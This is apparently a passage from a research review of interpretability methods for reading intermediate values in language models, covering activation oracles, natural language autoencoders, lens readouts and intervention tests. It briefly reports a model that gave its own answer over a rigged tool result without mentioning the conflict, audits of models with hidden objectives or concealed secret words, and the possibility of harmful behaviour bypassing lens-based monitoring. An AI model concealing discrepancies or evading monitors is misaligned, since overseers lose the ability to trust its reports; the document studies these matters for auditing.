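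Relations and plans are even harder to read from a list of tokens, because the list doesn't show how the tokens are connected. In a couplet whose first line mentions a carrot and ends "had to grab it", a high rank for "rabbit" doesn't show whether the model plans to use the word as a rhyme or is just representing an animal that eats carrots.

A language model that takes the vector as input could write all of this out in sentences, but it could also write plausible sentences about things that aren't in the vector.

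### Inserting a vector into another prompt

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) and SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024) need no training. A researcher saves a vector from one run of the model, then runs the model again on a prompt such as "Explain the meaning of X", replacing the vector at X with the saved one. The later layers process the saved vector as if the model had computed it from X, and the model continues the prompt in words.

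The model never learned to describe inserted vectors, so it may continue the text as it ordinarily would instead. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* cites a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues, *Faithful-Patchscopes*, which found that familiar word associations can override the information in the vector. The model could describe a vector for a purple banana as "yellow". This is a serious weakness for reading intermediate values. If a model has wrongly retrieved 75 as tungsten's atomic number, a readout based on common associations may return 74, the correct value, and hide the error.

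### Answering questions about a vector

In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about activation vectors. The training data come from conversations in which an instruction sets the assistant's topic, such as a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. Researchers save vectors from these conversations and pair them with questions whose answers they know from the instruction.

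In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues broadened the training and called the resulting models activation oracles. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. It learns from LatentQA's questions, from yes-or-no classification tasks, and from predicting the text before or after a vector. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes how the vector h enters the oracle. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the oracle's second layer the vector r at that position becomes

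r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

The formula rescales h to the length of r before adding it, so the oracle receives the direction of h but not its length. If r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and h = (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9).

A researcher can ask an oracle directly which number the model has computed. But the training questions are mostly about text, and none of the three sources provides labels for intermediate values such as the 21 in (4 + 17) × 2. The oracle therefore has to generalise from questions about the model's input text to questions about values the model computed.

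The oracle can also use details in the question to invent an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. The oracles also gave confident but invented answers. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), fine-tuned oracles can also fail to name particular concepts even when the vector contains them.

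### Describing a vector well enough to rebuild it

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need questions with known answers. An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes a vector h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training makes the squared distance between the two vectors as small as possible:

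loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average vector h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA has a loss of 0.15, the NLA's FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means the NLA does no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

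The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would need to represent at the end of each one. They trained both halves of the NLA on these descriptions, which gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original style, then raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8.

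The verbaliser takes a single vector as input, usually from about two-thirds of the way through the network. At the line break after "had to grab it", the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 described a plan for a comic verse that would probably end in "rabbit". The explanations for this poem also quoted an introductory line about a short, sweet verse, but the prompt contains no such line.

### Scoring whole phrases against the vector

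Concept Lens, from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (August 2026), proposes a phrase in one step and tests whether it fits in another. To propose phrases, it takes high-ranking tokens from the Jacobian lens or the R-lens as possible first tokens, then has the model under study complete each one, so "black" might become "black hole".

To test a candidate, the method puts it in a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. Vectors from that unrelated sentence, minus their usual values, give a vector v for the candidate. The method translates v to the layer it is reading and, apart from the final normalisation, ranks candidates by

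score = cos(J_l v, J_l h)

Here J_l is the lens matrix for layer l and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A phrase's score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose it.

The researchers tested this on 2,400 prompts with a known intermediate concept of several tokens, using five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They counted a success if the concept reached the top ten at any layer in a band fixed in advance:

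| Readout | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Template lens | 21.7% |
| Concept Lens, starting from the Jacobian lens | 36.6% |
| Concept Lens, starting from the R-lens | 54.5% |

Most failures happen before scoring, while the method is proposing candidate concepts. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80.2–98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens. With only the method's own proposals, it did so in 23.1–61.9% of cases.

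The proposal step is given the original prompt, unlike the judges that read token lists in the filler study. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the right phrase 89.9% of the time. Therefore only the score, not a proposal such as "black hole", is evidence about the vector. The score can also detect things that the model never writes. For two puzzles with the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", the method found "youngest person" for the one with consistent clues and "contradiction between the statements" for the one with inconsistent clues.

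### How often the sentences give the right value

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026) is the closest test of NLAs on unwritten calculations. Hu and Greenblatt gave the models about 900 competition maths problems and made them answer immediately. They ran publicly released NLAs on the last vector before the answer, and five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each explanation. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, and each model solved 45 of them.

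| What the explanation contains | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, when right | 84% | 78% |
| The same, clearly singled out | 42% | 44% |
| The model's answer, when wrong | 47% | 38% |
| The same, clearly singled out | 0% | 10% |
| Reasonably coherent reasoning, when right | 16% | 16% |
| Reasonably coherent reasoning, when wrong | 1% | 0% |

The "singled out" rows are more informative than the others because the explanations often end in a string of guesses, such as "4" or "41" or "4, or 4", where a small number can easily appear by luck. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B did much worse than these two.

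The explanations sometimes include intermediate values. For the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma's explanation included the formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. In another problem, 12 scouts and 3 leaders need 3 bottles of water each. The explanation mentioned 15 people but also contained the nonsensical "15 × 4 = 15". For the number of diagonals in an octagon, the explanation gave the formula n(n − 3)/2 and the answer, 20, but omitted the intermediate values 5 and 40.

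Hu and Greenblatt also had the graders assess whether an explanation showed the values that the model computed. No answer key lists those values because the same problem can be solved in several ways, so the grade depends on what the grader finds plausible. Brauer and colleagues checked token lists against an answer key of exact intermediate numbers, but researchers have hardly tested verbalisers this way.

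A simpler experiment suggests why exact numbers are difficult. Hu and Greenblatt took a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys and varied only the price. For all three NLAs, the variants' average vector approximated their individual vectors better than the NLA's reconstructions did, so the FVE was below zero. Gemma's reconstructions changed with the price, Llama's changed slightly, and Qwen's barely changed. An NLA can therefore have a good FVE on ordinary text, where vectors differ by topic and style, and still be too imprecise to distinguish 24 cents from 25.

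In the best-documented case involving an exact number, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, asked it to use a code execution tool, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate tracing method found features for numbers ending in 91 while the model was still reading the question. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence about this one prompt, though 491 is the final answer rather than an intermediate value.

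In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a similar test on an NLA for Qwen3-8B, using problems from the MATH benchmark. Their judge looked for a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula, so the test doesn't measure numerical accuracy. Scores rose early in training and then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about the calculation may contribute too little to reconstruction, so other content gradually replaces it in the explanation.

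Verbalisers do much better on single words. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, built vectors by analogy, as in

king − man + woman ≈ queen

They made 30,176 such combinations from 905 words and gave the resulting vectors to the released NLAs for four models. When the vectors came from the position of the word itself, the explanation contained the exact target word 80–87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word. In cases where the vector for the third word alone ("woman" in this example) never produced an explanation containing the target, the combined vector still did 77–82% of the time.

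This is the clearest success rate for a checkable value in a verbaliser's output. However, the researchers computed these vectors, and each one contains little besides the words in the analogy, whereas an intermediate value in a real calculation shares its vector with the topic, the format and the expected next token. At later token positions, the smaller models' results depended partly on the third word of the analogy.

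### Fluent explanations with false details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes a text that gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation for Qwen identified a statement about someone's real name but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Researchers call such invented details confabulation.

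Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released. One judge saw only the explanation and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compared the explanation's claims with the text.

| Released NLA | True continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
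| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The explanations contain plenty of information, but most of their individual claims fail the check. The check is too strict for intermediate values because it counts anything the text doesn't state or entail as unsupported. If an explanation correctly named Chandigarh in the question about Haryana's capital, the judge could mark it as a confabulation. This strictness doesn't explain the invented surnames, which are real errors.

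It isn't clear whether more training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Claude models. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Their confabulation index also counts writing defects, so these correlations don't measure false claims alone.

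False details survive training because the reconstructor often doesn't need the true ones to recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French barely reduced its FVE. This suggests that the explanations don't rely much on hidden codes, but also that the reconstructor mostly uses their general meaning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in an audit of a released NLA. One explanation it examines passed the reconstruction test with a score of 0.94 even though the reconstruction depended on three false codes.

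For 316 false claims, the same audit checked whether the true value that the explanation had missed appeared in the model's own vocabulary readout. That value was in the top 50 only 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA reads, and about seventeen times as often at layer 27. The NLA may therefore produce some false details because the true value isn't yet readable at the layer it reads, although a vocabulary readout can also miss values that are present.

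Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and trusting a detail more if it recurs at several token positions. In their tests, broad claims were right more often than specific ones. Removing a true claim also tended to hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims. This advice suits an auditor who wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested. It is less helpful for intermediate values, because a theme doesn't distinguish 21 from 22.

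Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction criterion itself is the problem. Successful reconstruction shows that an explanation has enough information to identify a vector, but the explanation can still describe that vector wrongly. For example, "The passage about the singer Kristopher Ellis" might lead the reconstructor to the right vector if no other passage is similar.

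Denamganaï proves a version of this point. If someone swaps "21" and "22" in every explanation and gives the reconstructor an extra step that swaps them back, every reconstruction is as good as before, but anyone who reads the explanations gets the wrong number. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore can't rule out this kind of error.

To measure the effect in practice, Denamganaï wrote a true account of each of about 95 conversations and made rivals by altering one or two claims. Monitors then ranked the accounts, and their scores ran from 0%, for a monitor given evidence from the wrong conversation, to 100% for a perfect ranking. From NLA explanations of Qwen2.5-7B, monitors could tell which conversation an account described, scoring 58–74%. They did far worse at separating true accounts from altered ones:

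| What the language-model judge read | Score against altered accounts |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |
| NLA explanation, Gemma 3 12B | About 25% |
| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| NLA explanation, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| Logit lens tokens | At most 7% |

The oracle received one generic request that didn't ask about the disputed claims, so a well-chosen question might have raised its score. Still, an altered claim is much like a wrong intermediate value, since everything around it is correct.

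Training can reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps at the end of training in which a judge rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little harm to most other scores. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, which would make them worse for finding a specific number.

### Does the value come from the vector or the verbaliser?

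In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li and colleagues ask whether a verbaliser tells its reader anything beyond what the input text and general knowledge already provide. The verbaliser could recover the question from the vector and either repeat it or work out the answer itself. In either case, the reader may see a correct 21 that the model under study never computed. Lek and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that descriptions can reflect the verbaliser's own knowledge.

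Hu and Greenblatt saw something very similar in an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. When they gave it the vectors from the text of a maths problem, it reliably wrote a convincing solution with the right answer. It did so just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle was probably reconstructing the problem and solving it itself.

In one test of the NLAs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented explanations from the problem statement alone. A single invented explanation usually reconstructed the vector less accurately than the real one, but the best of ten was as accurate. Real explanations therefore seem to carry only a little more information about the vector than an average guess, and their reconstruction scores can't show that they contain the model's reasoning.

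Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. They accept that a verbaliser could infer things that the vector doesn't encode, and that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their tests, which they use to compare NLAs with each other. They also point out that the verbaliser can't copy a whole training text into an explanation, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. This limit doesn't prevent copying in arithmetic, since (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 fits easily into an explanation. They also speculate that a verbaliser should be less able to draw new conclusions than a model with the whole text, because it is given only one vector.

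Gemma's wrong answers provide a partial check on whether the verbaliser is solving the problems itself. When Gemma got one of the 123 easier problems wrong, the verbaliser's explanation mentioned Gemma's wrong answer 47% of the time and the correct answer 24% of the time. A verbaliser that solved the problems well by itself would mention the correct answer more often than the wrong one. But Gemma's verbaliser started as a copy of Gemma, so it might make the same mistakes.

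Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author, using either the text or NLA explanations of a few vectors. It did better with the explanations for almost all of 32 ways of asking. The explanations evidently reveal information that the model doesn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this information can also be inferred from the text.

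Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the most convincing control, using models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's vectors from the fine-tuned model's vectors on the same input, and the verbaliser described the difference. The input didn't contain the word, and the verbaliser came from the original model, which hadn't been trained on the secret. Its explanations still revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned models.

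By contrast, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model with a hidden objective, they built the NLA from that same model. Its explanations sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study behind the objective, but the verbaliser's own weights already contained knowledge of that study, so these explanations are weaker evidence about what any one vector contained. The discovery is useful to an auditor whether it came from the vector or the weights.

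Researchers can't hide a sum from a verbaliser in the same way, because any model that recovers 4, 17 and the plus sign can add them itself. A comparable control for arithmetic would need either a verbaliser that can't do the calculation or a model under study that has learned an invented operation its verbaliser has never seen.

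## Interventions that test whether the model uses the value

A lens or probe may find an intermediate value in the residual stream even if no later layer uses it. To test whether the model uses the value, researchers replace it partway through the run and check how the output changes. For example, if a model computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 relies on the intermediate value 21, changing that value to 30 should change the answer from 49 to 30 × 2 + 7 = 67.

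The prediction has to be this specific because almost any large disturbance can disrupt the calculation, and a change from 49 to 12 would show only that the researchers had done so. If the model still prints 49, it may not use the value, but the researchers may also have picked the wrong layer or missed a second copy of it.

Whether replacing an intermediate value changes the model's answer can depend on the layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Claude Opus 4.5 with this sum, whose steps give 21, 42 and then 49. To replace 21 with another number, they averaged the residual stream over many prompts in which the first step gives that number, subtracted the average over prompts in which it gives 21, and added the difference to the vector at a single layer. At around 71% of the network's depth, this made the answer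 implied by the new number more likely than 49. Much earlier or later, it had no effect. Replacing 42 worked at around 79%, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The model presumably no longer uses 21 once it has computed 42, so someone who replaced 21 only at 85% depth would wrongly conclude that the model never used it.

### Transplanting the contents of the dots

The values a lens finds over filler tokens could be by-products that don't affect the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested this by moving the contents of the filler positions from one question to another.

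In each layer, a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later positions can read. The key determines how much attention the token gets, and the value (a different sense of the word than in "intermediate value") is the information that attention passes on. The model stores both in the KV cache. Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on two questions, the donor and the target. They copied the donor's cache entries for the filler positions into the target's run at every layer, left the target's question unchanged, and let the model answer.

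For one-fact addition, the target and donor questions add the same number to different facts. Suppose the target question is Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and the donor question is Søren Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93 (42 + 93 = 135). If the answer depends on the contents of the dots, the transplant should push the model towards 135.

Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer moved from rank 96 to rank 11 in the target's next-token predictions. The model output the donor's answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of cases where it had originally answered the donor's question correctly and the target's incorrectly. The effect also appeared with counting tokens and with shorter filler, and it grew with the filler's length.

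Results were similar for equations, where the model has to compute the value. Across 409 pairs, the transplant moved the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs, but to the donor's answer in only 6.4%. In the other 28%, the model gave an answer that was wrong for both questions.

Brauer and colleagues used two-fact sums to test which of the 53 filler positions matter. Each pair of sums shared one element and differed in the other. The team used the logit lens to find the positions where the differing addend was the top-ranked number in more than 15% of examples at one or more layers. They then transplanted either only those positions or only the rest.

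| Addend that differs | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Donor's answer printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where the lens finds it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where the lens finds it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

For the first addend, 12 positions produce 93% of the full shift, or about 5.4 places per position, compared with 0.3 for the other 41. (The gains from the two groups total more than 70 because the effects of separate positions don't simply add.) The researchers chose the 12 positions by what the lens showed there, so the result is good evidence that the lens finds positions that matter to the answer. The 93% figure depends on the cutoff, though. The researchers also tried cutoffs of 20% and 30%, which selected fewer positions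 and localised the effect less well, and chose to report the results for 15%.

### Why the rank changes a lot and the answer rarely does

A token can rise dozens of places in rank and still be very unlikely. Suppose 128 has a logit of 20, 135 has a logit of 4, and 94 other tokens lie between them, so 135 ranks 96th. If the transplant raises 135's logit to 12 and moves it above 85 of those tokens, it ranks 11th but is still about 3,000 times less likely than 128, because e⁸ ≈ 3,000. Most of the tokens it passed also had almost no chance of being printed.

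The transplant also leaves Mozart's name in the question, and the answer position still attends to it somewhat. DeepSeek V3 gets 54% of one-fact sums right with no filler, so it must have a way to answer that doesn't go through the dots. After a transplant, the two sources of information conflict, which may be why many changed answers match neither question.

The rank shift is therefore evidence that the dots contribute to the answer, but the low swap rate suggests that they rarely determine it alone. The 13% isn't an estimate of how often the model uses the dots.

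What the dots contribute is less clear. A cache entry holds everything the model has stored at that position, which could include Kierkegaard's name, his age, 42, and the finished sum, 135. Since both questions add 93, the donor's own answer is the same as the predicted answer, so transplanting only the finished sum would produce the same result as transplanting his age. A donor question that added a different number would distinguish the two. If the donor question used Kierkegaard's age plus 20, its own answer would be 62, but the target's answer should still move towards 135 if the dots pass on his age.

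The finished sum is less likely to explain the two-fact results, because the lens finds the first addend mostly early in the filler and the sum mainly right before the answer. Most of the 12 positions therefore probably don't hold the sum, but they could still carry the name "tungsten" instead of the number 74. The transplants show that the model uses what is at those positions, but not that it uses the number the lens displays.

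### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues made a narrower change. Their lens-coordinate swap exchanges two concepts in a vector and leaves the rest of the vector alone. It uses the Jacobian lens's vectors for the two words: v_s for the word to remove and v_t for its replacement. These form the two columns of a matrix V. The swap first works out how much of each lens vector h contains:

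c = V⁺h

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the best-fitting pair of amounts even when the two lens vectors overlap. The swap then exchanges the two amounts, which the formula writes as σ(c), and adds the difference to h:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

In a toy case with three coordinates, let the lens vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and the one for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0). The vector h = (3.3, 0.4, 7) is 3 times the "spider" vector plus 0.5 times the "ant" vector, plus a remainder of (0, 0, 7). Swapping the two coefficients gives h_new = (2.3, 2.4, 7) and leaves the remainder unchanged.

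When the researchers made this swap at every token position of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Only pushing the model to say "ant" wouldn't produce "6", so the later layers must have looked up the number of legs for the new animal.

They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category as the original. The answer implied by the replacement became the top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates aren't comparable with the 13% for filler transplants, because the swap changes the concept at every position, while the transplant leaves the original fact in the question.

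In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the first swap doesn't change the answer directly. If the vector for "spider" contained a little of "8" and the one for "ant" a little of "6", and this caused the change, swapping the animals should work at the same depth as swapping the numbers.

A rhyming couplet gives another reason to think that later layers use the swapped concept. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" made the model end the line with "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning", which suits the new ending.

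### How much of the effect goes through the lens directions

The lens vectors describe only a small part of the residual stream, so other parts might represent the same concept and affect the answer just as much. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the model's vectors over prompts that imply the concept in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split this direction into a part made of up to 25 lens vectors and a much larger remainder.

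| What they swapped, over 90 two-step questions | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The lens part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

The 28% probably came mostly from later layers converting the swapped remainder back into lens vectors. In the last test, the researchers blocked this by resetting the concept's lens coordinates to their original amounts at every layer and position, and most of the effect disappeared. The 28% is therefore weak evidence that the model also uses the concept in a form the lens can't describe.

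However, the 6% may be too low. Resetting the coordinates prevents later layers from writing "ant" there, but it also keeps "spider" at its original strength, which competes with the change. The comparison between 61% and 28% doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the small lens part accounts for most of the effect on these questions.

A broader test removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this over the widest band of layers lowered Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but hardly affected its accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on finding an answer in a given text. On school maths problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The model evidently relies less on keeping an intermediate value in these vectors when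 it writes the value down.

### Why swaps of number words fail

If several parts of the network can read the same lens vector, one swap should change the answers to several questions. For example, swapping France for China should change the capital, language and continent the model names. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question for each.

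The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials overall, including 42 of 48 for countries but none for number words. In the failed trials, the original answer usually still ranked first, and the new one often appeared lower in the ranking. Doubling the size of the change raised the number of successful trials to 101.

Swaps tended to fail when the original word's lens vector was weak to begin with, probably because the swap barely changed h. For example, if h contains 0.6 of one word's lens vector and 0.5 of the other's, the formula exchanges two nearly equal amounts. A failed swap of this kind therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the number.

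Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small integers in parts of the residual stream that the lens doesn't cover, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for the number tokens. In either case, the lens would not reliably show the numbers the calculation depends on.

Yet the same method works on some numbers that the model has computed itself. In Sonnet 4.5's calculation of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the researchers tried these swaps:

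| Swap | Implied answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Became the top prediction |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Became the top prediction |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Became the top prediction |
| 7 for another number | Varies with the number | More likely, but not the top prediction |
| 4 or 17 for another number | Varies with the number | Almost none |

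The first two rows are especially strong evidence of use. The same number, 63, leads to 133 or 70 depending on which step it replaces, as expected if later layers carry out the rest of the sum. The model therefore uses at least some numbers in the form that the lens reads. It apparently adds 4 and 17 in a different form, since changing the 17 that the lens shows during this calculation has almost no effect.

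### Readable but not used, and used but not readable

The Spanish passage from the introduction to readouts is a fuller example of this. After Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model also named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, and the franc instead of the peseta as the old currency. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. The results were much the same across eight passages.

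The model must use information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it doesn't need the copy in the lens vector for "Spanish", perhaps because it can rely on the Spanish words themselves. An unchanged answer shows only that the model doesn't need one particular representation, not that it doesn't use the information.

The lens can show a value that conflicts with the rest of the model's representation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose in the lens, but a probe for Python code, with the lens part removed, hardly changed, although it responded strongly to real Python code. An auditor who read only the lens might conclude that the model had mistaken the code for Python.

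Line length, which guides the model's line breaks without appearing in the lens, is the opposite case. The researchers applied a swap that would turn any number in the forties into the corresponding number in the sixties:

| Task | Original output | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| State the line's length | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | "F" | "S" |
| Continue the text | Breaks the line at about the right column | Breaks it at the same place |

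Across eleven passages, the swap reliably changed the answers to the two questions but not the line breaks. For the line breaks, both the readout and the intervention gave negative results, even though the model must have been tracking the length in some way. The two tests use the same lens vectors and would both miss a value that those vectors don't capture, so their agreement adds little evidence that the value is absent.

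Something similar happens with grammar. A sentence in the past tense raised the output of a tense probe by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. This suggests that the model's vectors contained the tense even though the lens did not show it as a word.

A model may therefore be using an intermediate value even when the readout is empty. Asking the model about the value may make it appear in the lens, as it did with line length, but this changes the task, so the result doesn't show how the model handles the value when nobody asks. Partly for this reason, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching the lens is enough to monitor a model. They suggest that training could make a harmful behaviour so routine that it bypasses these directions, as line-breaking does.

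### Scoring an intervention against an algorithm

Researchers can also test a whole proposed algorithm with many interventions of this kind. Suppose the base problem is (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the proposal is that the model computes S = 4 + 17, doubles S and adds 7. Researchers run the model on the base problem, but replace the part of its vector that supposedly holds S with the same part from a run on a source problem, such as (10 + 20) × 3 + 1. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. The source problem has different later steps, so its own answer, 91, can't be mistaken for this prediction.

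Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model's output matches the algorithm's:

IIA = (pairs where the output matches the prediction) / (all pairs tested)

If 80 of 100 pairs match, the IIA is 80%. An IIA near 100% means changing this part of the vector has the same effect as changing S in the algorithm.

The right part is hard to find because the model may spread S over many coordinates. Researchers therefore use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to re-express the base and source vectors in new coordinates. They replace some of the base's new coordinates with the source's and convert the result back. Suppose φ turns a two-number vector (p, q) into (p + q, p − q), and the first new coordinate holds S. A base vector of (3, 1) becomes (4, 2), and a source vector of (5, 4) becomes (9, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate gives (9, 2), which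 converts back to (5.5, 3.5).

*MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes a competition to find such variables. Entrants submit a map and a location in the model. The benchmark intervenes at that location and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Its arithmetic task has about 75,000 additions and subtractions of one- and two-digit numbers, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", phrased in six ways.

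Such a test can target a carry instead of a complete number. In 27 + 35 = 62, column addition carries a 1 from the ones to the tens. If the model adds this way, replacing that 1 with a carry of 0 from another sum should change the answer to 52.

The benchmark fixes the pairing of inputs in advance, so entrants can't choose pairs that favour their method, and it scores entries on a private test set. Its interventions use only values that the model produces on some input, which the doubled lens swap doesn't guarantee. In the toy example, the swap would leave −2 of "spider" and 5.5 of "ant", an unnatural combination that might affect the output for other reasons.

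Mueller and colleagues add that a model should generally be able to do a task before researchers look for the algorithm it uses. Llama 3.1 8B gets 96% of the addition problems and 88% of the subtraction problems right, while GPT-2 small gets 0% and 10%.

### Can a flexible enough map fit any algorithm?

A high IIA can be misleading if the alignment map is very flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any neural network perfectly with any algorithm. These assumptions include that different inputs give different internal vectors, and that each possible output results from some internal vector.

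In rough terms, the map can do the calculation itself. If every sum produces a different vector, a flexible enough φ can identify the whole sum from the vector, compute 4 + 17 = 21, and store 21 in a separate coordinate. After the researcher replaces 21 with 30, the reverse map can return a vector that makes the network print "67". The IIA would be perfect even if the network had never added 4 and 17. A probe that computes an answer from the operands raises the same problem, but here the map also controls what goes back into the network.

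Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. On a task where the model reads a sentence about two people and has to name the one who receives something, they used nonlinear maps to reach an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. On a different task, judging whether pairs of items are equal, they reached an IIA of over 80% on randomly initialised networks.

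Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem but may miss values that the model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma, and argue that there is no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, so the simplicity of the map needed may be more informative about the model than the score alone.

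The objection affects how to read the benchmark's results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved scores for locating variables in a competition using the benchmark. These methods may have found variables that linear maps miss, or the nonlinear maps may have done more of the calculation themselves. A useful control would be to fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights and report the difference in scores, much as Hewitt and Liang compared probes trained on real labels with probes trained on random ones.

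A linear map may often be enough for numbers. A circle of digits lies in a plane, so a linear map can select that plane and replace both coordinates together. It can do the same for a number code made of several circles, using more coordinates.

The objection is much weaker against the filler transplants and lens swaps, because neither uses a map trained to produce the predicted answers. Brauer and colleagues copied the cache entries unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues calculated their lens vectors from average effects over ordinary text, so fitting the vectors to that question can't explain the change from 8 legs to 6.
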